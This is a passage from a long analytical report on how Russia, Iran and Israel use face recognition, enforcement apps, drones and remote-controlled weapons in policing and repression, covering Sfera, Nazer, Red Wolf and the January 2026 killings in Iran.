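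|---|---|---|
| Small quadcopter | Follow a suspect, film a crowd, drop tear gas | Hold anyone |
| Long-range strike drone | Almost none | Hit one person in a city without endangering others |
| Smoke-laying robot | Release tear gas | Keep people from coming back |
| Supply robot | Carry barriers and equipment | Search a flat |
| Casualty robot | Take away someone whom officers have already restrained | Get an unwilling person on board |

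The robot that evacuates casualties comes closest to being able to make an arrest because it carries people, but those people are either willing or unconscious. The war has given Russian engineers little reason to work on gripping someone who resists. It has produced a great deal of video for training software to recognise and track targets, but hardly any data on restraining people.

The war has also shown that some drone operators will attack individual civilians they see on a screen. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry concluded that Russian drone crews had committed crimes against humanity by hunting civilians around Kherson, in southern Ukraine. Those crews were attacking people in an enemy country, so we can't infer that they would do the same to a crowd in Moscow.

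### Moscow's cameras and Sfera

In 2017 Moscow had 160,000 surveillance cameras, of which just over 3,000 used face recognition. By 2024 it had around 230,000, a third of them linked to face recognition, according to *Surveillance of the population*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency (EUAA). The metro's system, Sfera, photographs passengers as they pass through the gates and compares their faces with a database. If it finds a match, officers in the station usually reach the person within seconds or minutes.

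*Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent*, a 2023 Reuters investigation by Masri, gives the best account of how this works in practice. Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, stood alone in Pushkin Square with a home-made poster calling for peace. A little over a week later, in May 2022, officers stopped him after he entered a metro station on his way to an anti-war protest. They told him the system had flagged him because of his activism. They released him after a few hours, but other officers detained him again on his way home.

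Masri reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in the metro. All but one understood from the officers that face recognition had flagged them. The police held them for between ten minutes and 18 hours and charged none of them.

The Russian authorities first used cameras mainly to find people after protests. In 2021 OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political repression, recorded at least 454 detentions in the days after a protest, 363 of them after a single rally on 21 April in support of Alexei Navalny, the jailed opposition leader. After the invasion of Ukraine, the police began to detain people beforehand, and OVD-Info counted at least 141 preventive detentions in 2022. Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022* shows that 37 took place on Victory Day, 9 May, and 43 on Russia's national day, 12 June.

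OVD-Info counts at least 595 cases in which the authorities used face recognition against dissenters. That total is the sum of 454 and 141, so it probably excludes cases after 2022. According to EUAA, police also detained several people in the days after Navalny's funeral in March 2024, reportedly after identifying them from cameras or online videos.

These are small numbers for a city of 13 million, but detaining a few dozen experienced protesters on the morning of a protest may be enough to keep a crowd from forming. It is hard to know how much the cameras have reduced protest, because Russians who criticise the war also risk years in prison, and many of the most active protesters, including Chernyshov, have left the country.

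Sfera may also reduce how many people have to know the reason for an arrest. Masri reports that on Victory Day in 2022, two officers stopped Luba Krutenko, an architect, in the metro and told her that a camera had recognised her and that she was on a wanted list. Later, at a police station, another officer explained that they wanted to keep her away from an anti-war protest. The first two may have known no more than they told her. An officer who thinks he is stopping an ordinary wanted man has less reason to refuse, so a machine that only assists the police could still make defection less likely.

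### From protesters to conscripts and migrants

Moscow's police now also use face recognition against migrants and men contesting conscription. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) reported that police had detained a 19-year-old in the metro while he was contesting his call-up and taken him to a conscription centre, where about 20 other young men were reportedly in similar circumstances. In August 2026 the interior ministry announced that it had detained about 140 migrants in a metro raid with the "newest technology", according to Радио Азаттык's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов*. The weekly Argumenty Nedeli identified the technology as face recognition and reported that the raid took a few hours.

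Moscow's mayor, Sergei Sobyanin, said in August that the facial recognition system Sfera was operating in 60 regions and had led to the detention of more than 30,000 wanted criminals in the past year, according to Вести.ru's *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*. That would be more than 80 a day. Sobyanin was campaigning for the ruling party at the time, and his figure doesn't separate thieves from activists or draft evaders on the wanted list.

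Moscow police started using cameras to find Navalny's supporters months before the city's face payment service, Face Pay, began in October 2021. This makes it doubtful that Sfera was a fare payment system that the police later took over, as Sania and colleagues describe it. Their description may fit other cities better, where face payment could prepare passengers and equipment for police use. Vedomosti reported that every working metro in Russia offered face payment by December 2026.

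Russian law does little to limit this. Sania and colleagues note that Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts law enforcement and the security services. In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Moscow had violated the rights of a lone protester whom police had identified in this way, but Russia had already left the court's system.

Russia's surveillance is much thinner outside the big cities. According to *AI in an iron grip*, by the independent Russian outlet The Insider, only about 7 percent of the country's 15 million cameras, or about a million, were linked to AI in May 2026. These are concentrated in richer places such as Moscow and Tatarstan. The Insider also describes Spider, a project meant to help the FSB, the domestic security service, pick out activists and forecast protests from news reports. The contractor, a politically connected company from Kazan, could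 not get it to work.

### Drones and robots in police hands

By comparison, the police have few mobile machines. Traffic police in some regions use drones to film dangerous overtaking, but an officer on the ground usually stops the driver. In October 2026, riot police and special units of the National Guard, Russia's main force for controlling protests, held an exercise near Moscow that involved drones, according to Regions.ru. Such exercises also prepare units for Ukrainian drones or for service at the front, so this one isn't good evidence of a plan to use drones for crowd control.

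Moscow scheduled a trial of robot dogs for late August 2026. CNews reported that a private company, Q Group, had developed software that lets several of the robots patrol a site together, record violations and interact with people. The robots were to guard infrastructure, and the city's department for business and innovation, not the police, announced the trial.

People still do the Guard's daily work. In Moscow, its crews answered about 3,500 alarms in one week of November, and the Guard detained about 2,000 people and protected more than 200 public events, according to Агентство «Москва»'s *Около 3,5 тыс. раз росгвардейцы в Москве выезжали по тревоге 16–22 ноября* (2026). An alarm is a simple automated sensor, but a person still has to go and see who set it off.

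### Chips, parts and the front

Nvidia and Intel stopped shipping to Russia in March 2022. But Masri found customs records showing that at least 129 shipments of Nvidia products reached Russia through third parties between April and October that year. At least 57 contained graphics processors, which speed up face matching. Russia still buys chips through semi-legal schemes and pays extra for them, according to The Insider. As in the Gulf, a chip shortage would limit Russia's ability to read messages en masse more than its ability to recognize faces.

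Russia depends even more on China. Its small drones need Chinese motors, batteries and cameras, and some need Chinese optical fibre. China tightened its export rules for drone parts in 2024, but the parts still reach Russian factories. Beijing could do a lot of damage by stopping this trade, though it has little reason to weaken a friendly government. It is more likely to sell Russia finished police robots, which would be useful because Russia's own humanoids are far behind. One of them, AIdol, fell over on stage at its debut in Moscow in November 2025.

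The bigger obstacle is the war, which takes most of the machines and many of the men. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, says captured plans show that Russia will spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027 (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). The same money would buy about 200,000 Chinese humanoid robots at $56,000 each. The police have a reason to want machines because they are already short of officers, but they must compete with the front for drones, engineers and operators.

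This could change quickly if the war ended. Drone factories would need new customers, and tens of thousands of trained operators would need jobs. The police could hire some of them. Others might be bitter about the war and know how to build an armed drone from parts bought online, which would give the government another reason to strengthen internal security.

Ukraine's drone attacks also make it difficult to use networked machines inside Russia. Since May 2025 the authorities have repeatedly switched off mobile internet, saying that Ukrainian drones use it to navigate. Monitors counted more than 2,000 local shutdowns in July 2025. A patrol robot that relied on the mobile network would lose contact with its operator during each shutdown, and an officer's handheld device might lose its connection too. If the government cut the internet to stop protesters from organising, it could also disable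 the machines it wanted to use against them.

Fixed cameras can get round this by running on cables, and the police could have a separate radio network. Flying is harder, because a police drone over Moscow would face jamming and nervous air defence crews. According to the mayor, those crews shot down 84 drones approaching the city on one day in June 2026. Jamming doesn't affect drones controlled through a thin optical fibre, which are used at the front, but in a city the fibre would catch on wires and traffic.

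### The Wagner mutiny

The Kremlin has a better reason than most governments to want enforcers who can't rebel. On 23 June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin, head of the private military company Wagner, turned his men against the defence ministry. By the next morning they had occupied the army's southern headquarters in Rostov-on-Don, almost without resistance, and a column was driving towards Moscow. It shot down several military aircraft. Prigozhin stopped the column about 200 kilometres from the capital after Belarus's president negotiated a deal, and died in a plane crash two months later.

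Most of the soldiers and police along the route neither joined the mutiny nor tried to stop it, much as the Bangladeshi army stood aside in 2024. Putin also had no stronger ally to call on, unlike the government of Kazakhstan, which Russian-led troops had helped in January 2022.

Drones might have helped to stop the mutiny. Russian crews have learned to destroy targets like a column of lorries and armoured vehicles on an open motorway, and a few hundred loyal operators could attack one from a distance. Russia's wartime drone industry is therefore better suited to stopping an armed mutiny than to controlling a crowd. But the army holds most of the drones, so a rebellious general would have them too. This is the guardianship dilemma again, and the two brigades in Putin's own reserve would solve it only if their commanders stayed loyal.

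As far as is known, Putin responded to the mutiny by strengthening a human force, the National Guard. He had created it in 2016, put his former bodyguard Viktor Zolotov in charge and made it report directly to the president, a typical form of coup-proofing. Estimates usually put its strength at around 340,000. Within days of the mutiny, Zolotov announced that the Guard would get tanks, and in August 2023 Putin signed a law allowing it heavy weapons. The Guard also took in some former Wagner fighters. There is no reliable public count of its growth since then.

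This is only weak evidence that Putin prefers men to drones. In the summer of 2023 he could buy tanks at once, while a drone force for internal security would have taken years to build. His enforcers had also been fairly reliable against protesters. Police detained more than 19,000 people at anti-war protests in 2022 without any known large-scale refusal. In the best-known refusal in the Guard that year, 115 men from the North Caucasus lost their jobs for not going to Ukraine. Putin may therefore worry more about armed men with ambitious leaders than about riot police who refuse to use force on protesters. But if he bought many armed drones for the Guard and kept them near Moscow instead of at the front, that would suggest he no longer trusts men alone to protect him.

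### How far Russia has got

Cameras already produce most traffic fines in Russia, so much routine enforcement needs little police time. Russia has extended automated enforcement to conscription. Under a 2023 law, a man who receives an electronic call-up notice may not leave the country, and if he fails to report, he can lose the right to drive or take out a loan. The state can impose these restrictions through its registers, without sending anyone to his home.

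Sfera can identify wanted people at metro gates, including people who have committed no offence, and direct officers to them, but the officers still have to detain them. The system's coverage is much lower outside the large cities.

Russia still relies on riot police and the National Guard to suppress crowds. It could adapt its drones and smoke-laying robots to deliver gas, and it has many machines that could kill protesters, but it is not known to have used either against a crowd at home.

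## What does Iran show about automated enforcement under mass protest?

Russia has mostly needed its cameras to find individual protesters. Iran's government had similar tools but faced crowds in every province. It had spent several years partly automating enforcement of its dress code for women, and Russia's main strike drone is a version of an Iranian design. But when mass protests broke out in December 2025, the government put them down with rifles, shotguns and machine guns, all fired by people.

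### A report under the Nazer app

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. In September 2022, Mahsa Jina Amini, a 22-year-old, died in custody after the morality police arrested her over her headscarf, and protests continued across the country for months. Many women then stopped covering their hair, and the authorities began doing some of their enforcement by phone instead of on the street.

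The best-documented tool is Nazer, an app that lets police and civilian volunteers report women in vehicles for not wearing a hijab. The authorities vet the volunteers first (UN News, *Iran protests*). The UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran obtained a copy of the app and described how it works in its *Report of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2025).

Suppose a volunteer sees a woman driving through Tehran without a headscarf and enters the number plate, place, date and time into an app. The app flags the car online and alerts the police, and the registered owner immediately gets a text message warning her that she has broken the dress code and will lose the car if she ignores the warning. If she does, officers have to find the car and take it away. Since September 2024, volunteers have also been able to report women in taxis, ambulances and public transport.

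The media scholar Emily Blout quotes a similar text sent in 2023 to a driver for the ride-hailing company Snapp. It gave the address of the offence and the time to the minute, and warned that after another offence his car would be "automatically impounded for 15 days", though at most the decision to impound was automatic.

Unlike Hangzhou's traffic robots, Nazer relies on volunteers to spot violations and uses software to send warnings. It is cheap because it needs only phones, volunteers and a vehicle register. But it depends heavily on the volunteers' accounts, since a plate number and a time do not show whether anyone's hair was uncovered.

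Punishing owners also makes them enforce the hijab rule themselves. Blout reports that many Snapp drivers refuse to pick up unveiled women because they could lose their cars. Shops and restaurants that serve these women risk fines and closure.

### Drones, cameras and phones

In April 2024, the authorities used drones to check women's dress in Tehran and the south of the country, according to the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran. That month, Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran also reportedly installed face recognition at its entrance gate to monitor female students.

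There is little independent evidence about such systems. Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, noted that for years no reporter had managed to document the details of the face recognition software. It also cited a man who publicly asked why a municipality's cameras were showing photographs of passers-by on large screens, with their age and gender. Software can guess age and gender without knowing who someone is, so the screens do not prove that the cameras could identify anyone.

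Phones may be easier to trace than faces. Blout describes devices that imitate phone masts, much like the boxes Chinese police use. She says officers can combine data from these devices with camera footage and readings from contactless identity cards. In her example, a woman walks unveiled through a square in Isfahan and gets a warning text within fifteen minutes. Blout built the example from two women's cases, so the fifteen minutes should not be taken as a measured response time.

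Officers kept making arrests in person. In April 2024 the police began a nationwide campaign, the Noor plan, which put more officers on the streets. A rights group counted at least 618 arrests of women under the plan that year. Courts convicted some women using "pictures submitted by the police", and most of those sentenced were fined.

### What a million texts achieved

According to Blout, the authorities said they had sent 1 million warning texts, confiscated 2,000 cars and referred more than 4,000 repeat offenders to the courts in three months of 2023. That is one confiscated car for every 500 texts. Such a low rate could mean that most drivers put their scarves back on after a warning, or that the police had no time, or no wish, to follow up most of the warnings.

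Later events favour the second explanation. By 2025 women were going without the hijab in unprecedented numbers, and a journalist told Blout that the authorities were reluctant to make mass arrests because "there are just too many of them". Kaviani reported in *Where Did Iran's Hijab Police Go?* that the patrols had largely vanished and uncovered hair was common, although the law had not changed.

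Once enough people ignore the texts, the government has to send officers after many of them or let everyone see that it won't carry out most of its threats. Automation made this worse in one respect, because the government could send more texts with almost no extra effort, while seizing each car still took as much work as before.

Politics also held enforcement back. In December 2024 the Supreme National Security Council suspended a harsher dress-code law that would have allowed fines of up to $12,000 and up to ten years in prison. In 2026 war and economic trouble gave the government more reasons for caution, according to AP's *Iran hesitates to clamp down on defiance of headscarf rules* (2026). Karimi and Lister's *Iranian women defy efforts by hardliners to enforce wearing of hijab* (2026) describes how hardliners kept pushing for stricter enforcement. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran tightens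 monitoring of hijab compliance, social media in Tehran court* cites a BBC Persian report that the morality police had returned to the streets.

Iran's experience is a poor test of how far routine enforcement can go without people, because its main penalty, impounding cars, requires officers. The UN mission found at least one case in which a woman's bank account was closed. A government that automatically deducted fines from bank accounts could have punished far more women without sending officers, but it would also have risked angering far more families.

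### The killings of January 2026

On 28 December 2025, merchants in Tehran's markets closed their shops over inflation and the falling currency. According to the UK government's *Country bulletin Iran* (2026), the protests became the largest since the 1979 revolution, spreading to all 31 provinces and turning against the country's clerical rulers. They peaked on 8 January, and that evening the government cut off the internet, mobile phones and landlines. The next day, the National Security Council reportedly ordered the security forces to crack down "without any restraint".

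The *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, 2026) lists the forces that deployed on the night of 8 January as special police units, plainclothes agents, the Revolutionary Guards (a military force created to protect the Islamic Republic) and the Basij (the Guards' volunteer militia). Witnesses in Tehran and the nearby cities of Karaj and Fardis saw security forces fire shotguns, rifles and heavy machine guns at crowds.

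The commander of the special police units said the police had used no firearms, only water cannons, paintball guns and flashbangs. His denial did not cover the Guards or the Basij, and the hospitals were full of people with gunshot wounds.

News reports also described Iraqi militiamen helping to suppress the protests, although the UN mission does not list them among the forces deployed that night. If the reports are right, Iran had foreign forces to draw on, as Bahrain did in 2011.

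Estimates of the death toll differ widely. HRANA, which appears in the table, is a US-registered news agency run by Iranian human rights advocates.

| Source of the count | Deaths | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans, an Iranian state body | 3,117, including 690 people it called "rioters" | 21 January |
| HRANA, confirmed deaths | 6,221, with another 17,091 under investigation | 28 January |
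| HRANA, later estimate | More than 7,000, including up to 6,500 protesters | 23 February |
| Estimates collected by the UK government | About 12,000 to 20,000 | Mid-January |

The state's count and HRANA's both include security force deaths, which HRANA estimates at 200 or more. One of the highest estimates of the total toll, 12,000 or more, came from an exile broadcaster citing sources in Iran's security council and presidential office, but the blackout prevented outsiders from confirming it. Even the state's figure is more than twice OHCHR's estimate for Bangladesh in 2024, and most of the Iranian victims died within a few days.

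The violence quickly suppressed the protests. American monitors cited in the UK bulletin recorded 116 protests in their 9 January update, 22 on 11 January and 7 on 13 January. The blackout must have hidden some protests, but witnesses also described quiet streets and security forces everywhere.

Iran had a lot of people to send against protesters. Outside estimates usually put the Revolutionary Guards at around 190,000, though many of them serve in missile, naval and other units that do no policing. The police probably number a few hundred thousand. Estimates for the Basij range from under 100,000 full-time members to about a million people it could call out. There is no public evidence that any large unit refused to fire, so the government did not suffer the defection that brought down Sheikh Hasina.

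### What drones and cameras contributed

Surveillance did little to prevent the protests. Systems for spotting uncovered hair and tracking known dissidents could not have predicted when merchants would lose patience with the currency. The first strikes were public, so officials did not need automated surveillance to detect them.

Drones played some part once the crowds had formed. Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed*, which summarises a CNN report, describes a campaign of surveillance drones, communications blackouts, psychological operations and lethal force. Despite the headline, none of these is an automated use of force. Forbidden Stories also describes a propaganda video of drones watching protesters, which suggests the authorities wanted people to know about them. The UN mission's account of the weapons used in January includes no armed drones. Surveillance drones can show commanders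 which streets are filling up, but there is no good evidence of how much they helped.

The blackout probably hindered the government's own technology. Even a domestic network took several days to restore, so volunteers could not have used an app like Nazer over the mobile internet during the worst of the killing. Intelligence officers also lost the messages that people would otherwise have sent. But the government could still send texts itself, and in mid-January it was sending daily warnings about the "enemies" it blamed for the unrest, while ordinary people still could not text each other.

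The technology may have helped more with the arrests that followed. *Consolidated findings of the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission* (2026), a UN report on Iran, cites a rights group's estimate that the authorities had arrested more than 50,000 people by the end of February. That is about 800 a day from the start of the protests, roughly ten times the rate Moscow's mayor claimed for Sfera.

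Iranian officers had many ways to find people without using cameras. They inspected phones at checkpoints, and in Ilam they raided a hospital where injured protesters were being treated. A man in the northwest said plainclothes officers had stormed his family's home, arrested his brother and cousin, and taken every laptop and phone (Al-Monitor, 2026). Officers could use the contacts and photographs on each phone to find more people.

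Cameras probably identified some of those arrested, but nobody has published anything like the court cases that Masri reviewed in Moscow. Blout notes that experts still disagree about whether Iran used face recognition against protesters even in 2022.

### Strikes on the enforcers

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a new bombing campaign against Iran. The campaign killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and also targeted the people who had put down the protests and the buildings they used. ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, counted more than 900 strikes by mid-March. At least 30 percent hit core sites of domestic control, including more than 100 strikes on police facilities and more than 70 on Basij facilities.

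On 11 March Israeli drones attacked Basij checkpoints in Tehran, Karaj and Shiraz. ACLED suggested the aim was to divide the rank and file and make dissent easier, but did not expect a mass uprising soon. Some human rights groups estimated that about 4,000 security personnel had died since the war began. That is a small share of the hundreds of thousands who work in internal security, though the deaths may have frightened many of the others.

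Human forces proved hard to destroy in the strikes because units could move into schools, mosques and sports complexes and keep operating. A force of robots would be harder to disperse because it would depend on depots and a working network, and the government had cut the internet again on the first day of the war.

But robots would not stay at home for fear of drones. The authorities reportedly recruited children to staff checkpoints during the war, which suggests that too few adults were available or willing. This is better evidence that Iran needs machines than the events of January, when it had enough people and they obeyed orders.

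### Repression in late 2026

The security forces have kept control despite the war. In October, Reuters' *Iran’s wartime hunt for protesters at home and abroad* (2026), based on more than 75 interviews, described the fiercest repression in decades. Many Iranians said that fear was keeping people off the streets. Officers dragged a 15-year-old out of bed to arrest him. Software could have found the Instagram posts of Zahra, a student in Turkey, but officers repeatedly visited her family to deliver threats over them.

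The courts have added to the fear. In April they were barely working, and a lawyer quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said that many judges were staying home because Israel was bombing judicial buildings. But by November at least 121 people arrested over the January protests had been sentenced to death, according to a rights group cited in Rad's *Iran Executes Protest Detainees as Death Sentences Mount* (2026). The state's control also varies by region. Al-Monitor's *Iran executes two more men in case tied to January protests* (2026) reported that attacks on police were rising in the southeastern province of Sistan and Baluchistan.

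The government can use property seizures to punish people whom its officers cannot reach. ABC News (2026) reported that it has seized the Iranian assets of more than 400 journalists and artists living abroad. Judicial officials chose those targets, but a computer could carry out much of the seizure through bank and land records.

### Why the drone industry has not become a police force

Iran looks as if it could automate crowd suppression early. It makes drones in large numbers and has used them for years, and its government is willing to kill its own citizens. According to Israeli figures cited by the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, Iran launched more than 1,000 drones at Israel during the twelve-day war of June 2025. It has since fired many more, including at its Gulf neighbours.

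Most of these drones are poorly suited to policing a city. The best known, the Shahed-136, is about 3.5 metres long, carries a warhead of around 50 kilograms and normally flies to coordinates that its crew sets before launch. It could destroy a building where protesters were meeting, but it could not follow a march or pick out its leaders. The larger Mohajer-6 has a camera and can carry guided bombs, so it is better suited to watching a crowd or killing people in it. Small quadcopters would be the most useful for policing, and Iran can buy them or their parts from China. Blout notes that Chinese companies already supply Iran with surveillance equipment.

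Iran came closest to using armed drones against protest in September 2022, when the Revolutionary Guards attacked Kurdish opposition groups in northern Iraq with missiles and drones. Protests over Amini's death were spreading in Iran at the time, and the Guards accused the groups of stirring up the unrest. Inside Iran, the Guards relied on firearms against the protesters.

Unsuitable machines are only part of the explanation, because Iran's drone industry is large enough to build quadcopters that drop gas or grenades. More importantly, the government did not need them. Its forces were numerous and obedient, and they cleared the streets within days. Armed drones would have helped mainly if those forces had refused to fire. The Guards also control much of Iran's drone force, so using it would still have left the government dependent on the Guards.

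Cost and the war make it difficult for Iran to change course. Even if humanoid robots could do the job, replacing 300,000 enforcers with Chinese models at $56,000 each would cost about $17 billion, nearly 4 percent of Iran's annual GDP. The equivalent share for China is less than 1 percent. Iran also needs its drone factories and engineers for the war.

That could change if the fighting ends and the government comes to doubt its security forces. Iran would then have experienced drone crews, a recent shortage of checkpoint staff and a population with thousands of deaths to avenge. If the Basij or the special police units began testing small armed or gas-carrying drones, that would be a sign that Iran was moving toward automated enforcement.

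### How far Iran has got

In routine enforcement, software can warn a car's owner about a dress-code offence within moments. But people still file the reports through the Nazer app and seize the cars, and mass defiance has made many of the warnings ineffective.

Cameras and phone data can help identify and locate people to arrest, although nobody outside the government knows how often they do. Officers still made the tens of thousands of arrests that followed the January protests, often at people's homes.

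Iran relies on the Revolutionary Guards, the Basij and the police to suppress crowds. In January 2026, security personnel used drones to monitor protesters but carried out the killings themselves.

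## What has Israel automated in the occupied territories?

Iran's government used its machines on its own citizens. Israel has independent courts and competitive elections, but in the West Bank it also governs about three million Palestinians who do not vote in those elections, although Israeli settlers there can. The army has held the territory since the 1967 war, and its commander there issues orders with the force of law. If a Palestinian and a settler each throw a stone on the same street in Hebron, the Palestinian faces a military court and the settler a civilian one.

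A national score for judicial independence is a poor guide to what the army can do to Palestinians. During the Covid pandemic, the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, tracked infected people through their phones. In April 2020 Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the government needed a new law to continue the tracking. Palestinians in the West Bank can petition the same court, but its judges usually defer to the army on security. Amnesty International's *Surveillance stifles activism* quotes Issa Amro, an activist in Hebron, on the army's surveillance: "We don't vote for who uses it." He added that Palestinians cannot go to court to change the rules, which overstates the legal barrier but is close to what happens in practice.

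### The Red Wolf checkpoint scanner

In the part of Hebron under full Israeli control, about 33,000 Palestinians live near some 800 settlers. Palestinians there have to pass through army checkpoints to reach shops, work and often their own homes, while the settlers use other roads.

In 2022 residents began to describe a new face recognition system, Red Wolf, at one of these checkpoints. The main source on Red Wolf is Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023), which draws on visits to Hebron and East Jerusalem and on testimony from soldiers. The system scans the face of each Palestinian who enters and compares it with databases that hold only Palestinians. If it finds a file with nothing against the person, he can pass, but the system can refuse him if the file lists him as wanted for questioning.

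The facial recognition system also denies passage to anyone who has no file and adds their face to the database, according to Amnesty's press release, *Israel using previously-unreported facial recognition system to 'automate apartheid' against Palestinians*. Eyad, a resident, told Amnesty that soldiers can say "your name is not in the database, as simple as that" and keep a person from their house.

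Red Wolf lets through only people it recognises, so a failure to recognise a resident can keep them from going home. If residents made 5,000 crossings a day and the system failed to recognise one face in 1,000, five people a day would be stuck at the turnstile until a soldier dealt with them. The same failure in Moscow's Sfera would not stop a passenger, because that system looks for wanted people and lets everyone else through.

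It is unclear how often soldiers overrule the system. Eyad says soldiers deliver the refusal. A commander said soldiers were training Red Wolf to recognise faces without human help, which suggests it still needed some. Soldiers also did much of the work of filling the databases. From 2020 they photographed Palestinians with a phone app called Blue Wolf, and commanders gave prizes to units that registered the most people.

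Amnesty argues that Red Wolf automates apartheid because it restricts only one group's movement. Israel rejects the term and says its restrictions are security measures. Amnesty accepts that some of them may have had legitimate security aims, but calls them disproportionate and discriminatory. It chose not to contact Israeli officials during its research, and had received no reply to an April 2023 letter when it published. Its account therefore lacks the army's side, and the system may have changed since.

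The authorities have other tools for routine enforcement. In September 2026 the Palestinian news agency Safa relayed a report that Israel uses AI to spot changes on Palestinian land, which speeds up home demolitions. Crews still carry out the demolitions themselves. The army has also approved electronic tags for people under movement-restriction orders. Daily Sabah's *Israel rolls out new system to tighten movement controls in West Bank* cites an Israeli broadcaster's report that the Shin Bet requested the tags because of settler violence. The army said the tags would apply to both Israelis and Palestinians, which makes them an exception to the pattern in Hebron.

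### Remotely operated turrets in Hebron and Al-Aroub

In autumn 2022 the army installed remotely operated guns above a street in Hebron and on a guard tower overlooking Al-Aroub, a crowded refugee camp. The guns can fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, according to the Associated Press article *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*. The army said the Hebron trial would use only sponge-tipped bullets and no live fire, according to a Haaretz article republished by AURDIP as *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*. Sponge-tipped bullets have caused serious injuries.

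A soldier chooses whom to shoot on a screen, selects the ammunition and can lock the gun onto a particular part of the body. Software then follows the target and delays the shot until it has adjusted for wind, distance and speed. Michal Mor, who runs the manufacturer, Smart Shooter, told the Associated Press that there is always "a man in the loop".

The soldier operates the turret remotely from inside the guard tower, so the distance is very short. The turret protects him from stones and firebombs, but it probably does not reduce the number of soldiers the army needs by much. Soldiers still entered Al-Aroub, where a student described almost nightly clashes in which they stormed the camp while the gun fired gas up and down the hill.

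The army argues that the turrets put fewer soldiers at risk, make their fire more accurate and let commanders supervise them better. Paul Scharre, a former US Army sniper now at a Washington think tank, agreed that better aim and a lack of emotion could reduce violence. Residents told the Associated Press that the guns fire without warning and have repeatedly drenched the camp in gas. Both accounts can be true, because a soldier can aim the gun accurately and still use too much gas. Better aim also doesn't answer Amro's objection that Palestinians have no say over who uses the weapon. He told Haaretz that the army was moving "from human to technological control" and testing Israeli industry's products on Palestinians.

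The army has other ways to control crowds remotely. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army installs new, remote-controlled weapon atop separation wall* describes a cannon in Bethlehem that sprays foul-smelling water. According to Haaretz, the army began using drones to drop tear gas on demonstrators in Gaza in 2018, and by 2021 the police were using them against demonstrators inside Israel. Citizenship therefore protects people less from these machines than from Red Wolf.

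### The See-Fires towers

Israel also has a lethal remote-controlled weapon called Roeh-Yoreh, or "See-Fires", made by the arms company Rafael. It combines a tower of cameras and sensors with a machine gun, and its operators sit elsewhere. The army has used it on the Gaza border since 2008. Harris (2016), reporting for NPR, visited a spot on the fence where soldiers in an observation room controlled a camera and a machine gun.

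On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, attacked these systems first. Its drones dropped explosives on some of the guns and on the generators of communications towers, according to the Middle East Institute, while snipers fired at the surveillance equipment. Thousands of fighters then crossed into Israel, and the attackers killed about 1,200 people. The Times of Israel's *Years of subterfuge, high-tech barrier paralyzed* concluded that the army had relied too heavily on remote cameras and guns.

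At least one gun still worked. Ynet's *Battle at Yiftach Outpost* describes how a lookout, Isabella Sanger, used it to fire at attackers escaping in a stolen army vehicle, then tracked and killed them when they fled on foot. But remote guns that depend on the same communications towers can all stop at once, whereas soldiers at separate posts can keep fighting when they lose contact with headquarters.

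The army nevertheless decided to bring the towers to the West Bank. Israel's Army Radio reported the plan on 15 December 2024, according to WAFA's *Israel plans to deploy automated weapon systems in the West Bank* (2024). According to Middle East Eye's *Israel to deploy automated weapons in occupied West Bank, report says*, the army wanted dozens of towers at settlement entrances and other key points to stop armed attacks and infiltration, and production had begun. Reconnaissance unit 636 would operate them.

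The word "automated" in these headlines is misleading. *Is New Technology the Best Security?*, from AFSI, an American group that supports the settlements, also describes soldiers firing the weapon by remote control, although it calls the weapon "Shoot on Sight". The bigger difference from the Hebron turrets is the ammunition. In 2022 the army said its trial did not include remote live fire. Two years later it was preparing to use remote live fire in the West Bank, to guard settlements rather than to disperse crowds.

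It is unclear how many of the towers the army has put up. About a year later, Ynet's *'See-Shoot' firing system on the way to Israel Police* still described the weapon as deployed near Gaza and mentioned none in the West Bank. The police planned to buy three, mainly to counter drone smuggling at the borders. Officials were also considering whether to use the guns against Palestinians who cross the security fence near Jerusalem without permission, which Ynet expected would raise legal questions if approved. Security forces already fired live rounds at people breaching the fence in some circumstances, so the system would automate an existing practice.

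Stone-throwers in Hebron are much less dangerous to a tower than a trained force with drones and snipers. But the difference may be shrinking. The Jerusalem Post reported that soldiers had seized more than 400 drones in the West Bank.

### Finding and arresting people

Face recognition also helps the police make arrests. In East Jerusalem, which Israel has annexed, they run Mabat 2000, a network of thousands of cameras. Amnesty mapped ten square kilometres and found one or two cameras every five metres. A Palestinian journalist told Amnesty that protesters who avoid arrest on the day of a protest know the police can use the footage to arrest them later.

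Soldiers and police still go to people's homes in the West Bank. According to The Jerusalem Post, the army carried out more than 12,000 raids in roughly the first half of 2026 and sent some 1,950 suspects to the Shin Bet for interrogation. That is about six raids for each suspect, though soldiers also raid homes to look for weapons or to show their presence.

Better sensors are of limited use without people to respond. The State Comptroller of Israel's *The Effectiveness of the Seam Line Barrier* (2025) compared the army's record of people crossing the barrier around Jerusalem with the police's record of alerts. The two did not match for January to May 2024, which the auditors thought might mean that the Border Police were not responding adequately on the ground.

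### A shortage of soldiers

Israel has little need for machines to guard against defection, because its soldiers in the West Bank mostly do not police their compatriots. In The New Arab's *Israel expands use of dystopian technology in the West Bank* (2024), the analyst Suleiman Bisharat said that the army wants such weapons because its soldiers have lost their conviction. He suggested that the army also hopes to shield them from prosecution.

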